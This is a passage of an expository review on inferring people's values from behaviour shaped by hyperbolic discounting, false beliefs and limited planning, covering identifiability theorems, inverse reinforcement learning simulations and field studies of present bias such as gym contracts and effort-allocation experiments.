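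The results also describe the worst case, and simulations are needed to show what usually happens. An observer can rule out rewards that cancel out by restricting the reward functions in advance. In the extreme case where only one step in the whole environment has any reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm. The 2016 model is also partly protected because it allows utility only from meals and the effort of walking, within fixed limits. But as Skalse and Abate point out, such limits help only if the person's true reward function satisfies them.

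### When the observer knows how the agent discounts

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the observer has the right model of the agent, unlike in the cases so far, and knows exactly how the agent discounts. The paper covers Naive and Sophisticated agents and adds a resolute agent, which makes a plan at the start and sticks to it even after its preferences change.

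The three agents act differently when deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a utility of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The resolute agent joins and exercises, the Naive agent joins and goes home, and the Sophisticated agent never joins.

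Skalse and Abate prove that many reward functions fit an agent's behavior, and that these can disagree about what would be best under a different way of discounting. This holds in nearly every environment where all episodes end within a fixed number of steps, provided the two ways of discounting differ in how much they reduce a reward one step away. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 halves such a reward, and without discounting it keeps its full value, so the result covers the 2016 paper's practice of judging Alice by her undiscounted utilities.

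Suppose Alice is at the door of a shop. She can go home, which is worth 4 to her at once, or go in. Going in might give her 10 now and −10 a step later, like a donut she regrets, or nothing now and 10 a step later, like a dull but healthy meal. With k = 1, she values either at 5, so she goes in either way. Without discounting, the donut is a mistake (0 against 4) and the healthy meal is the right choice (10 against 4).

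The observer could in principle work out which it is from her behavior one step earlier. At that point, her best plan is worth 2 if the shop sells the donut and 3.33 if it sells the healthy meal, so she should be more willing to approach the shop for the meal. But if the observer does not know how much she enjoys that part of the walk, an extra 1.33 units of enjoyment from the step in the donut case would hide the difference. Skalse and Abate show how to make such adjustments throughout an environment by working backward from the end.

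The problem appears whenever someone wants to judge an agent by a standard of patience other than the agent's own, even if the agent doesn't discount hyperbolically. The Oxford project does this when it treats discounting as a bias. An observer who accepted Alice's preferences at each corner would not face the problem.

### How much patience do choices reveal?

Economists found a related limit when estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices. The choices do not reveal how much people discount the future unless researchers make restrictive assumptions about the possible payoffs or how the world changes. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, traces this result to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

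A patient student who hates studying can behave exactly like an impatient one who only dislikes it. Suppose a student is equally likely to study or watch television tonight, so that under the softmax rule with α = 1 both options have the same total value. Studying adds 2 units of utility from tomorrow on. If the student weights the future at 0.9, studying must lower tonight's utility by 1.8 units to offset this. If the weight is 0.5, it must lower tonight's utility by 1 unit.

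The same method works for longer sequences of choices. The last choice depends only on immediate utilities, so it reveals them directly. For each earlier choice, a researcher can pick any discount factor, compute the value of the future and attribute whatever that value doesn't explain to immediate utility. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025; manuscript from 2020) extends the result to people with present bias. For every pair of β and δ values in quasi-hyperbolic discounting, exactly one set of utilities fits the data.

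A change that affects the future but not the present can distinguish the two students. If tomorrow's exam counts twice as much but studying is just as pleasant as before, the prospects at stake rise from 2 units to 4. The patient student will now study 86 percent of the time and the impatient one 73 percent. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) showed that each restriction of this kind produces an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation may have several solutions, but only finitely many.

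With present bias, there are two unknowns, β and δ, so researchers need at least two such restrictions and choices from at least three periods. Abbring and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, only a finite number of pairs (β, δ) then remain. Their proof assumes that the person is Sophisticated. They also report that the main identification claim in an earlier study of present bias in women's mammogram decisions has no implications for this kind of model.

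In practice, even two good restrictions may not be enough. The data usually determine the product βδ well but not β and δ separately, because the two enter the equations in almost the same way. A product of 0.72 could come from β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, which means present bias, or from β = 1 and δ = 0.72, which means steady impatience. Abbring and colleagues found this weakness in simulations and in an application to margarine purchases.

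The timing of a single task is even less informative. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who can do a task on any day before a deadline and whose net benefit from doing it varies randomly by day. A perfectly patient person will wait for an easy day and become less choosy as the deadline approaches, which looks like procrastination. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline gets closer, the data are consistent with any degree of impatience or present bias, given some pattern of daily benefits. This holds for both Sophisticated and fully Naive people.

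The online book's procrastination example therefore depends on assuming that the work is equally unpleasant every day, which the observer cannot check. If the observer also allowed for good and bad days, waiting until the last minute would no longer be clear evidence of bias.

Changing one's mind is also weaker evidence of time inconsistency than it seems. In Strack and Taubinsky (2026), *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, a researcher asks people in advance what they would choose, then asks again after they have learned something new. When people have a single favorite and like other options less the further they are from it, their answers rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one, which is rare.

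Suppose someone books a café every morning but wants donuts instead on four evenings out of five. On those four evenings, the donuts are better by 2 units. On the fifth, the person is craving vegetables and the café is better by 20. The café is better by 2.4 on average, so booking it was right given what the person knew in the morning. Wanting donuts later was also right, so the person was never inconsistent.

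### Patient people with poor foresight

Even the hyperbolic curve has another possible cause. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models people who care about the future exactly as much as the present. When they imagine a future reward, they get a noisy impression of its value, and the noise grows with the delay. They know this, so for more distant events they rely less on their impressions and more on what such events are usually worth.

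If a typical event is worth 0 and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay t, Bayes' rule gives a simple result. The best estimate of the reward is the impression multiplied by

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k is the variance of the noise after one period divided by the variance of rewards in general. This is exactly the formula for hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, someone whose impression of a reward seven days away is 16 should estimate its value at 2. If a typical event is worth something other than 0, the estimate moves toward that value instead, and the resemblance to discounting is less exact.

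These people also change their minds as a reward comes closer, because their impressions of it become more accurate. But they do not want to commit in advance, since their later selves will share their values and know more. Naive hyperbolic discounters behave the same way. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but by very little when a task with the same timing resembled foraging. Better foresight in familiar situations would explain the difference, but a fixed taste for early rewards would not.

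An observer using the 2016 model would probably classify such a person as Naive. The inferred utilities might still be about right, because in both cases they are the values before any weighting by delay. But the best way to help would differ, because a tempted person needs a way to avoid the donut shop, while a person with poor foresight needs better information about how the meal will feel afterward. Gabaix and Laibson predict that people with poor foresight will act more patiently with experience and more time to think, which gives researchers a way to test for it. They do not claim that poor foresight is the only cause of impatient behavior, and present bias may also contribute.

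### What would narrow the possibilities

Demand for commitment, meaning people's willingness to restrict their own later choices, is one of the most useful kinds of extra evidence. Beth's detour and Fred's nicotine patches are hard to explain by poor foresight alone. Abbring and colleagues suggest basing estimates of present bias on this demand, which they had not yet seen anyone do formally in models of this kind. But the approach cannot detect Naive people like Alice, because they do not seek commitment.

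Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify time inconsistency when they can measure in money how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the café example, researchers who know only which meal the person wants each evening can't tell that the preference for vegetables is ten times as strong as the preference for donuts. They could tell if they knew how much the person would pay to switch.

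Observing someone in several environments reduces the ambiguity if they plan optimally, since rewards that cancel out in one environment may not cancel out in another. Mindermann and Armstrong stress that this does not solve the problem when the person's rationality is unknown, because the fully rational, preference-free and anti-rational readings fit behavior in every environment. Records of the same person over many years would help an observer connect boring work with its eventual purpose, but they would not rule out any of these three readings either.

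Steinhardt and Evans consider giving more weight to choices people make after thinking carefully, asking experts or trying out the options. On this view, Fred's decision to buy patches is better evidence of his values than the cigarette he lights without thinking. The assumption is again normative, since behavior alone cannot show that reflection brings people closer to what they value. It is easier to defend than a detailed theory of error, because the observer does not need to know why people go wrong.

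An observer could also learn how people plan from tasks whose goals are already known, such as winning a game, and use that model of how people plan to infer their goals elsewhere. The observer would learn people's biases from data instead of listing them by hand, but would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they play a game as when they decide whether to smoke.

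## Simulation tests: ignore biases, assume them or learn them

An observer who uses tasks with known goals to learn how people plan needs a way to represent a planner that nobody has described in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network for this and tested it on simulated people with known rewards.

Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes too late. The student underestimated the work. An observer who blamed hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this could delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

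### Learning the planner from data

The simulated people walked around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of people: an optimal planner, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident planner who overrated the chance of moving in the intended direction, and an underconfident planner who underrated it. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose by the softmax rule, for twelve in all.

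The network takes a map and a reward for every square, and returns the probability of each move from each square. It repeats one step ten times, updating the value of every square from the values of its neighbors, much as an exact planner would. Training sets the details of this step, so the network can learn to plan as a biased person does. To model the planner, the researchers hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its moves match the person's. They can also estimate what the person wants by adjusting the rewards while holding the network fixed.

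Their first algorithm learns the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then infers the rewards on 1,000 others. The second has no known rewards, so it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, which builds in the assumption that people are roughly rational. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 grids.

To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network on optimal or softmax agents instead of on the person in question, which amounts to ignoring the bias. They also tried an exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice. Averaging their results separately for noise-free and noisy people gives the following scores:

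| Planner used for the inference | Noise-free people | Noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network learned with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the gain from learning. For the optimal noise-free person, the exact planner earned 98.1 percent, and the two learned networks earned 86.9 and 88.5 percent. The exact planner also did best for every other noise-free person, and for these people the learned networks did no better on average than the network that assumed optimal choice.

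The exact planner often failed badly with noisy people, earning just 9 percent for the one whose only fault was softmax noise. Across all twelve people, it did worse than both learned networks. The authors' conclusion therefore holds only if the exact planner's assumption about noise is roughly right.

Part of the gain from learning comes from fitting the noise rather than the bias. The noisy hyperbolic discounters help separate the two, because the network that assumed softmax choice already allowed for their noise. That network earned about 76 percent, while the network trained with known rewards earned almost 99 percent. The network trained without known rewards also earned about 76 percent, so it seems to have learned nothing useful about hyperbolic discounting without examples of what the discounters wanted.

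The assumption of rough rationality is even more important. When the researchers left out the initial training on an optimal agent, the second algorithm earned 2.6 percent for each of the twelve people. This failure is unsurprising because Mindermann and Armstrong proved that any reward fits some planner. Yet the version without that training predicted behavior best. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that started out rational. The exact planner, which had recovered the rewards best, predicted 26 percent. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that a model can predict well with the wrong values, and ranking these three methods by prediction gives the reverse of their ranking by how well they recovered the rewards.

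### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Shah and colleagues' scores combine the effect of a bias with the errors of an approximate planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, removed the planner's errors by using worlds small enough to compute the posterior exactly.

Chan and colleagues modeled each bias as a change to one part of the standard planning rule. Softmax noise replaces the value of the best action with a weighted average of all the actions' values. Optimism inflates the probability of good outcomes, and short-sightedness lowers the discount factor or stops planning after a few steps. They simulated each bias at many strengths in 20 random worlds, with 64 candidate reward functions and up to 30 observed steps.

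When the observer knew the agent's exact bias, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had some strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational agent. The researchers had expected rational agents to be the easiest to interpret. Optimism was the most informative bias, followed by what they call the illusion of control, although that bias was most informative when the agent underestimated its control over events.

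Behavior reveals a reward's value only if different values lead to different behavior. In one gridworld, a rational walker always goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so this walker's route shows the smaller reward's value.

Alice's walk is informative for the same reason. If she did not discount, dinner at the café would show only that the later benefit of the vegetarian meal was above 10. Her stop at Donut North puts that benefit in a much narrower range, if the observer knows k. Even noise can help, because how often a softmax chooser visits each of two restaurants shows how strongly he prefers one to the other, whereas a perfect maximizer's choices show only which one he prefers.

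In a driving simulation, a driver's preferences were easier to infer when the driver planned fewer steps ahead. The driver had one of four possible reward functions and had to merge into traffic. The observer's log loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the average loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 (ln 4) for an observer who had seen nothing and thought all four equally likely. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed. This lowered the loss to 0.690, about what it would be if the observer had ruled out two of the four candidates.

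These gains depend on having the right model of the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer who assumed softmax choice regardless of the person's actual bias. The errors were much larger than the differences between biases, and the observer sometimes ended up worse informed than before seeing any behavior. For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward because a large one is too far away for them to consider when planning. An observer who assumes softmax choice will conclude that the distant reward is not much larger.

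Approximate knowledge of the bias often helped. In many cases an observer who assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed softmax choice, and so did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. This supports the Oxford project's use of simple bias models, although each simulated person had only one bias and the observer knew at least roughly what it was. The simulated hyperbolic discounters also correctly predicted their own later choices, so the results do not cover Naive agents like Alice.

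### Small errors in the model

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters how quickly inference deteriorates as the model gets worse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and the real person's, which is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

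Their first theorem is discouraging. If actions are continuous, then for any data and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes, yet whose rewards the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their illustration, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. If this person has certain extreme tastes, they are vastly more likely than the model implies to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one observed. The interval is so small that the model is still almost right overall, but the observed number is strong evidence for those tastes, and the observer misses it.

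Real people's quirks are unlikely to match an observer's data so precisely. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward. Roughly, this means that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, it keeps becoming less likely. The expected squared error is then at most proportional to the divergence.

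Sophisticated agents can violate this condition. Suppose the short route to the café and the way to Donut South begin with the same step. If the later benefit of the vegetarian meal is below about 14.7, Beth takes that step to get donuts. Between 14.7 and 20.8, she avoids that step and makes the detour. Above 20.8, she takes the step to go to the café, because she can trust herself to walk past Donut North.

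The bound can also be very loose. With five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, it allows a divergence of about 33 when the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the true one is 0.94. By comparison, if a person always takes the same action and the model picks among the five at random, the divergence is only ln 5, or about 1.6.

The simulations are better evidence that small errors do little harm. In gridworlds, the observer had to infer the value of a distant goal from people who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. In the video game Lunar Lander, it had to infer where a pilot was trying to land. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the reward error shrank with the divergence, and small divergences did not produce large errors.

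Skalse and Abate reached a more pessimistic conclusion about small errors in the discount rate, but the two results are compatible. Their theorem covers any reward function, including ones with huge rewards and losses that cancel out. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward function except one number.

### Learning from hard decisions

Some choices reveal little because the decision was too easy. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone needlessly and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. The doctor minimizes the expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats whenever that probability is at least 10 percent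 therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

If tests always settled the diagnosis, every competent doctor would treat exactly the sick patients, and their decisions would reveal nothing about c. Borderline patients do reveal it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

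decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If every probability of a heart attack is equally common, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738.

The result extends to doctors who ignore some of the evidence. Suppose a doctor in a hurry uses only blood pressure and heart rate. The decisions may look erratic to an observer who knows the full test results, because the doctor will treat some patients at low risk and send home some at high risk. But if the observer knows which measurements the doctor uses, the same formula applies to the risk computed from those measurements alone. If the observer must also work out which evidence the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires another technical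 condition.

Laidlaw and Russell's doctors may overlook evidence, but they interpret the rest correctly. If a doctor had false beliefs, the observer would misjudge her preferences. Suppose a doctor treats patients when she believes their risk of a heart attack is at least 30 percent, which implies that she considers a missed heart attack 2.3 times as bad as a needless treatment. If the patients at her threshold actually have a 10 percent risk, the observer will infer that she considers it nine times as bad.

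### Faster inference about limited planners

An observer who computes exact answers has to solve the whole planning problem for every candidate reward function. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the person doesn't solve the whole problem either. The simulated person searches for a plan until the search reaches a randomly drawn limit, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

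The observer keeps a small set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only once the person reaches the end of it. Ten hypotheses per goal were enough in most of the tests.

This observer can recognize a goal even when the person fails to reach it. In one puzzle, a walker wants a blue gem and uses up a key on the first door, without realizing that the route requires two other keys. The walker gets stuck, but the observer still concludes that the walker wanted the blue gem.

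Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that assumes softmax choice. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the moves:

| Problem | Possible goals | Limited-planner method | Standard method | Standard method, told the relevant states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
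| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

On the gem puzzles, the limited-planner method took 0.86 seconds per step, while the standard method took 154 seconds and did no better than guessing. The servers problem has about 10^30 states, far too many for the standard method to evaluate. When the researchers gave the standard method the states the person would visit, it ranked the true goal first more often than the limited-planner method in all four problems, as the last column shows. The limited-planner method's main advantage on these tests is therefore its ability to find the relevant part of a huge problem by itself.

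*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers how far ahead a person plans along with what the person wants. Considering many planning depths takes little more computation than considering one, because a 20-step search includes all the shallower searches. The method was tested on five agents in simulated mazes, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. It recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 percent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model. The softmax model's noise parameter was about the same for all five agents, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

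### Mistaken beliefs and failing memories

People can also plan well but fail because they misunderstand how the world responds to their actions. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) account for such misunderstandings in two stages. They first observe someone doing tasks with known rewards, and look for a transition rule under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. They then use this rule, instead of the real one, to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

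A single known task is not enough to identify a person's false beliefs. If someone is trying to reach one particular square, any behavior can be explained by supposing they think every action leads there. With several tasks, the same false belief has to explain trips to different places. It is also possible to restrict the candidate beliefs to outcomes that can happen in reality.

In simulated gridworlds, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from people with false beliefs of this kind, while the two-stage method inferred accurate ones. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method did better because it used known goals, which also improved the results for Shah and colleagues' hyperbolic discounters.

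The 2016 model does not include forgetting. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) adds it. In its simulation, a person looks at an object in a side room, then walks down a hallway and must turn toward the matching object. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability θ. When θ is 0.4, people look several times before they leave the room. When θ is 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back. When θ is 1, they skip the room and guess.

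After the observer had watched 100 steps, its average error in estimating θ was less than 0.01, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps. The test favored the observer, because θ had only eleven possible values and the observer had an exact model of forgetting.

The researchers then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Telling them where to go carried a larger penalty than reminding them. The assistant learned to leave people with good memories alone and to give more reminders to moderately forgetful ones. It gave direct instructions to people who forgot almost at once, since they would have forgotten a reminder too. An assistant that treated all mistakes as random noise would have no basis for choosing one kind of help over another.

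### Language models as part of the observer

A programmer still has to supply the possible goals, beliefs and limits for all these methods, but language models can take over some of this work. *MMToM-QA* (2024) is a set of test questions that require inferring goals and beliefs together. In one type of question, a person looking for something passes a container without checking it and does not go back to it later. The person evidently does not think the object is in there, so if the container is a likely place for one candidate object, the person is probably looking for something else.

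The benchmark's creators also built a solver in which a language model estimates the probability of an action given a goal and a belief. The solver then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates, without planning separately for every combination of goal and belief. Language models can also propose the hypotheses or write the agent program itself.

An observer can only infer explanations that are among its hypotheses, whoever wrote them. If a language model suggests that Alice likes donuts or does not know about the nearer shop, but never that she gave in to temptation, an observer using Bayes' rule will divide all the probability between the first two explanations. This is a realistic worry because Liu and colleagues found that language models tend to assume people are more rational than they are.

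### Tests with real players

Simulated people have only the limits programmed into them, and gains in simulation do not always carry over to human behavior. Jacob and colleagues' method had an advantage of 24 percentage points in simulated mazes, but its advantage almost vanished with human data. On human chess games it predicted 44.2 percent of moves, compared with 43.8 percent for an existing method that also adjusts to players' ratings. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colors, it identified the right color 84.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.9 percent for a softmax model. When the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty instead of by players' skill, the softmax model led by 83.5 percent to 82.7 percent.

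The inferred planning budgets were larger for stronger chess players and for players who had more time per move or faced stronger opponents. A model of human limits can therefore measure something real about people even when it hardly improves predictions of what they do.

Results from the game Lunar Lander are more encouraging. Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to land a spacecraft between two flags, and found that they flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Software then replaced each player's commands with ones that would have the effect the player expected. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the craft did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

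Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people playing the same game. They then gave the observer different models of the players, each a mixture of this program and near-optimal play. The closer the model was to the human players, the more accurately the observer inferred where they were trying to land.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on the moves of five people. It ranked the true goal first in 79 percent of cases on the gem puzzles and 73 percent on the word puzzles. Eight other people watched recorded walks and judged the walker's goal. The method's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method, even when that method was given the relevant states.

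In all these experiments the goal came from the game or the experimenters, so the researchers could check what the method inferred. Nobody can check Fred's goals this way, because they are his own. Chan and colleagues rely on simulations partly for this reason, since people's own reports of what they value may also be biased. Researchers also cannot give a volunteer just one bias, because people have a mixture of them, including some that nobody has described yet. A simulation can show that a method would recover Fred's values if he were a Naive hyperbolic discounter, but it provides no evidence that he is one.

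## Field data: contracts, effort and online feeds

Researchers can't directly observe what people really want, but they can compare what people do today with what they planned last week or paid for in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman named more realistic settings as a priority in 2016, when economists had already been collecting such comparisons for years. Most economists summarize the result as β, a parameter in quasi-hyperbolic discounting that equals 1 for someone without present bias and decreases as the bias gets stronger.

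Choices made at a single moment are rarely enough to estimate β, since steady impatience can produce the same behavior as present bias. Economists therefore look for plans that people later depart from in a predictable direction, or for offers of commitment, which appeal mainly to people who expect to be tempted.

### Paying for visits that never happen

People's choice of gym contract reveals how often they expected to go. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for up to four years. At the two larger clubs, a ten-visit pass cost $100 and a monthly contract usually cost $70 to $85. Members who paid at least $70 a month averaged 4.4 visits a month in their first six months, at about $17 a visit. Four in five of them would have saved money by buying ten-visit passes instead.

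An observer who assumed that gym members forecast their attendance correctly would conclude from the contract that they go at least twice a week, when they actually go about once. The observer would also overestimate how much members like exercise compared with staying at home.

The overpayment alone doesn't show that members are Naive. A Sophisticated person might choose a flat fee because visits that cost nothing extra are easier to make. Delays in cancelling are stronger evidence of naivety. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, and one in five members let at least four months pass.

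Suppose canceling takes effort worth $15 and saves $1 a day, and β is 0.7. Canceling today feels like a loss of $15, while canceling tomorrow feels like a loss of 0.7 × (15 + 1), or $11.20. A Naive member puts it off until tomorrow, then makes the same comparison the next day and puts it off again. A Sophisticated member foresees this and won't accept a wait of more than about six days, because canceling D days from now feels like a loss of 0.7 × (15 + D), which exceeds $15 for any longer wait.

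DellaVigna and Malmendier assume in their calculation that the effort of canceling is equivalent to $15 on average but varies from day to day. Naive members with a β of 0.7 then wait more than 60 days on average, and about a fifth of them wait more than four months, as in the data. Sophisticated members wait less than 15 days on average even if β is as low as 0.5. This is some of the best field evidence that the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents, illustrated by Alice and Beth, matters for real behavior.

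The 0.7 fits the data, but it is not a statistical estimate. The researchers assumed the cost of canceling, and the Naive model no longer matches the delays if that cost varies much more from day to day than they assumed. They also point out that members who overestimate their future efficiency would behave the same way even without a self-control problem. Their direct evidence on expectations is thin. It comes from interviews with 48 people at a California mall, who predicted an average of 9.5 gym visits for the next month, but nobody recorded their actual attendance.

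### Changing plans for dull work

A laboratory experiment can record people's plans directly. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of transcribing blurred Greek letters and playing Tetris. In week 1, participants divided the tasks between week 2 and week 3, at several exchange rates between earlier and later work. In week 2, with the work due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. They received $100 at the end regardless of how they split the work.

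The 80 participants in the main analysis had planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2. When the day came, they cut this to 24.1. To turn the change into a β, the researchers assumed that the unpleasantness of a day's work grows somewhat faster than the number of tasks. Someone choosing in week 2 then minimizes

(e₂ + 10)^1.59 + β(e₃ + 10)^1.59

where e₂ and e₃ are the tasks left for each week and 10 stands for a compulsory minimum. (Ordinary discounting over the week was close to zero.) The exponent comes from how participants responded to the different rates of exchange, and the estimated β is 0.89. With 50 tasks to divide one for one, such a person plans 25 for each week, because in week 1 both dates lie in the future and β reduces both terms equally. In week 2, β reduces only the second term, so the same person does about 21.5 tasks and leaves 28.5.

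People might also do less than planned because they were unexpectedly busy, which is not a bias. Augenblick and colleagues checked this in week 4 by letting participants choose whether an early plan or a later revision would probably be binding. When committing cost no money, 59 percent preferred to be bound by the plan. These participants had earlier cut their work for the day by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others. Someone who had changed plans for good reasons would want to be able to do so again, so the link between revising and committing favors present bias as the explanation.

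The same participants also divided cash between dates, and here β was 0.97, or 0.99 counting only three-week delays. Participants' bias over work was almost uncorrelated with their bias over money (−0.05). Ericson and Laibson explain that the two may differ because people discount experiences, and someone who can save or borrow need not enjoy a payment on the day it arrives. Donuts and cigarettes therefore illustrate preference reversal better than the standard choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, since reversals are weakest for money.

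### How large is the bias?

In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) pooled the published estimates. For money, they estimated β at 0.94 (95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) after correcting for selective reporting of stronger biases. For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86) and found no sign of selective reporting. The bias for effort lies between those for money and for consumption. In a 2021 version of the analysis, Wang and colleagues gave a corrected estimate of 0.87 for money, so the estimated bias over money has roughly halved.

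An observer could use these figures as a prior. The 2016 model gave its discount constant a uniform prior, but a program that watches someone eat could start from a β near 0.75. These figures are averages, though, and β varies a lot between people and between experimental designs. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to take effect. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made in week 2 had only a 9 percent chance of being carried out, so the true bias over such work may be stronger than a β of 0.89 suggests. This matters for Fred because his choice to light a cigarette is certain to take effect.

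Estimating naïveté is harder still. Fedyk estimated it by comparing people's predictions of their own choices with what they later chose, but that method assumes that present bias and awareness of it are the same for effort and for money. The Berkeley results make this doubtful. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that estimates present bias and awareness of it separately in each domain.

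False beliefs also remain a rival explanation to present bias. Breig, Gibson and Shrader separated the two by giving people information about their own past choices. Their responses ruled out present bias as the only source of their inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. Someone who always expects to have more time next week abandons plans as regularly as someone who is tempted, but may need only a reminder of how earlier weeks went. The 2016 model allows such false beliefs, but its agents would correct them over the weeks, and many real people evidently do not.

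### What commitment can show

Beth and Fred pay to restrain their later selves, but few people in experiments do. In the Berkeley study, 91 percent of participants declined to pay 25 cents to be bound by their plan. One might conclude from this that most people have little bias to restrain.

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, shows that this doesn't follow. He considers someone with a β of 0.7 who has to do a one-hour task. The effort costs $20 on average but varies daily, and each day of delay costs another $5. If the effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40, a Sophisticated person who stays free to choose the day expects to lose about $16 in total. Someone without present bias would lose $15. Committing to do the task on the first day costs $20 on average, because the effort may be high that day. The person is therefore better off without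 the commitment, even if it is free and even though they are strongly biased and know it. So the presence of demand for commitment is much better evidence than its absence.

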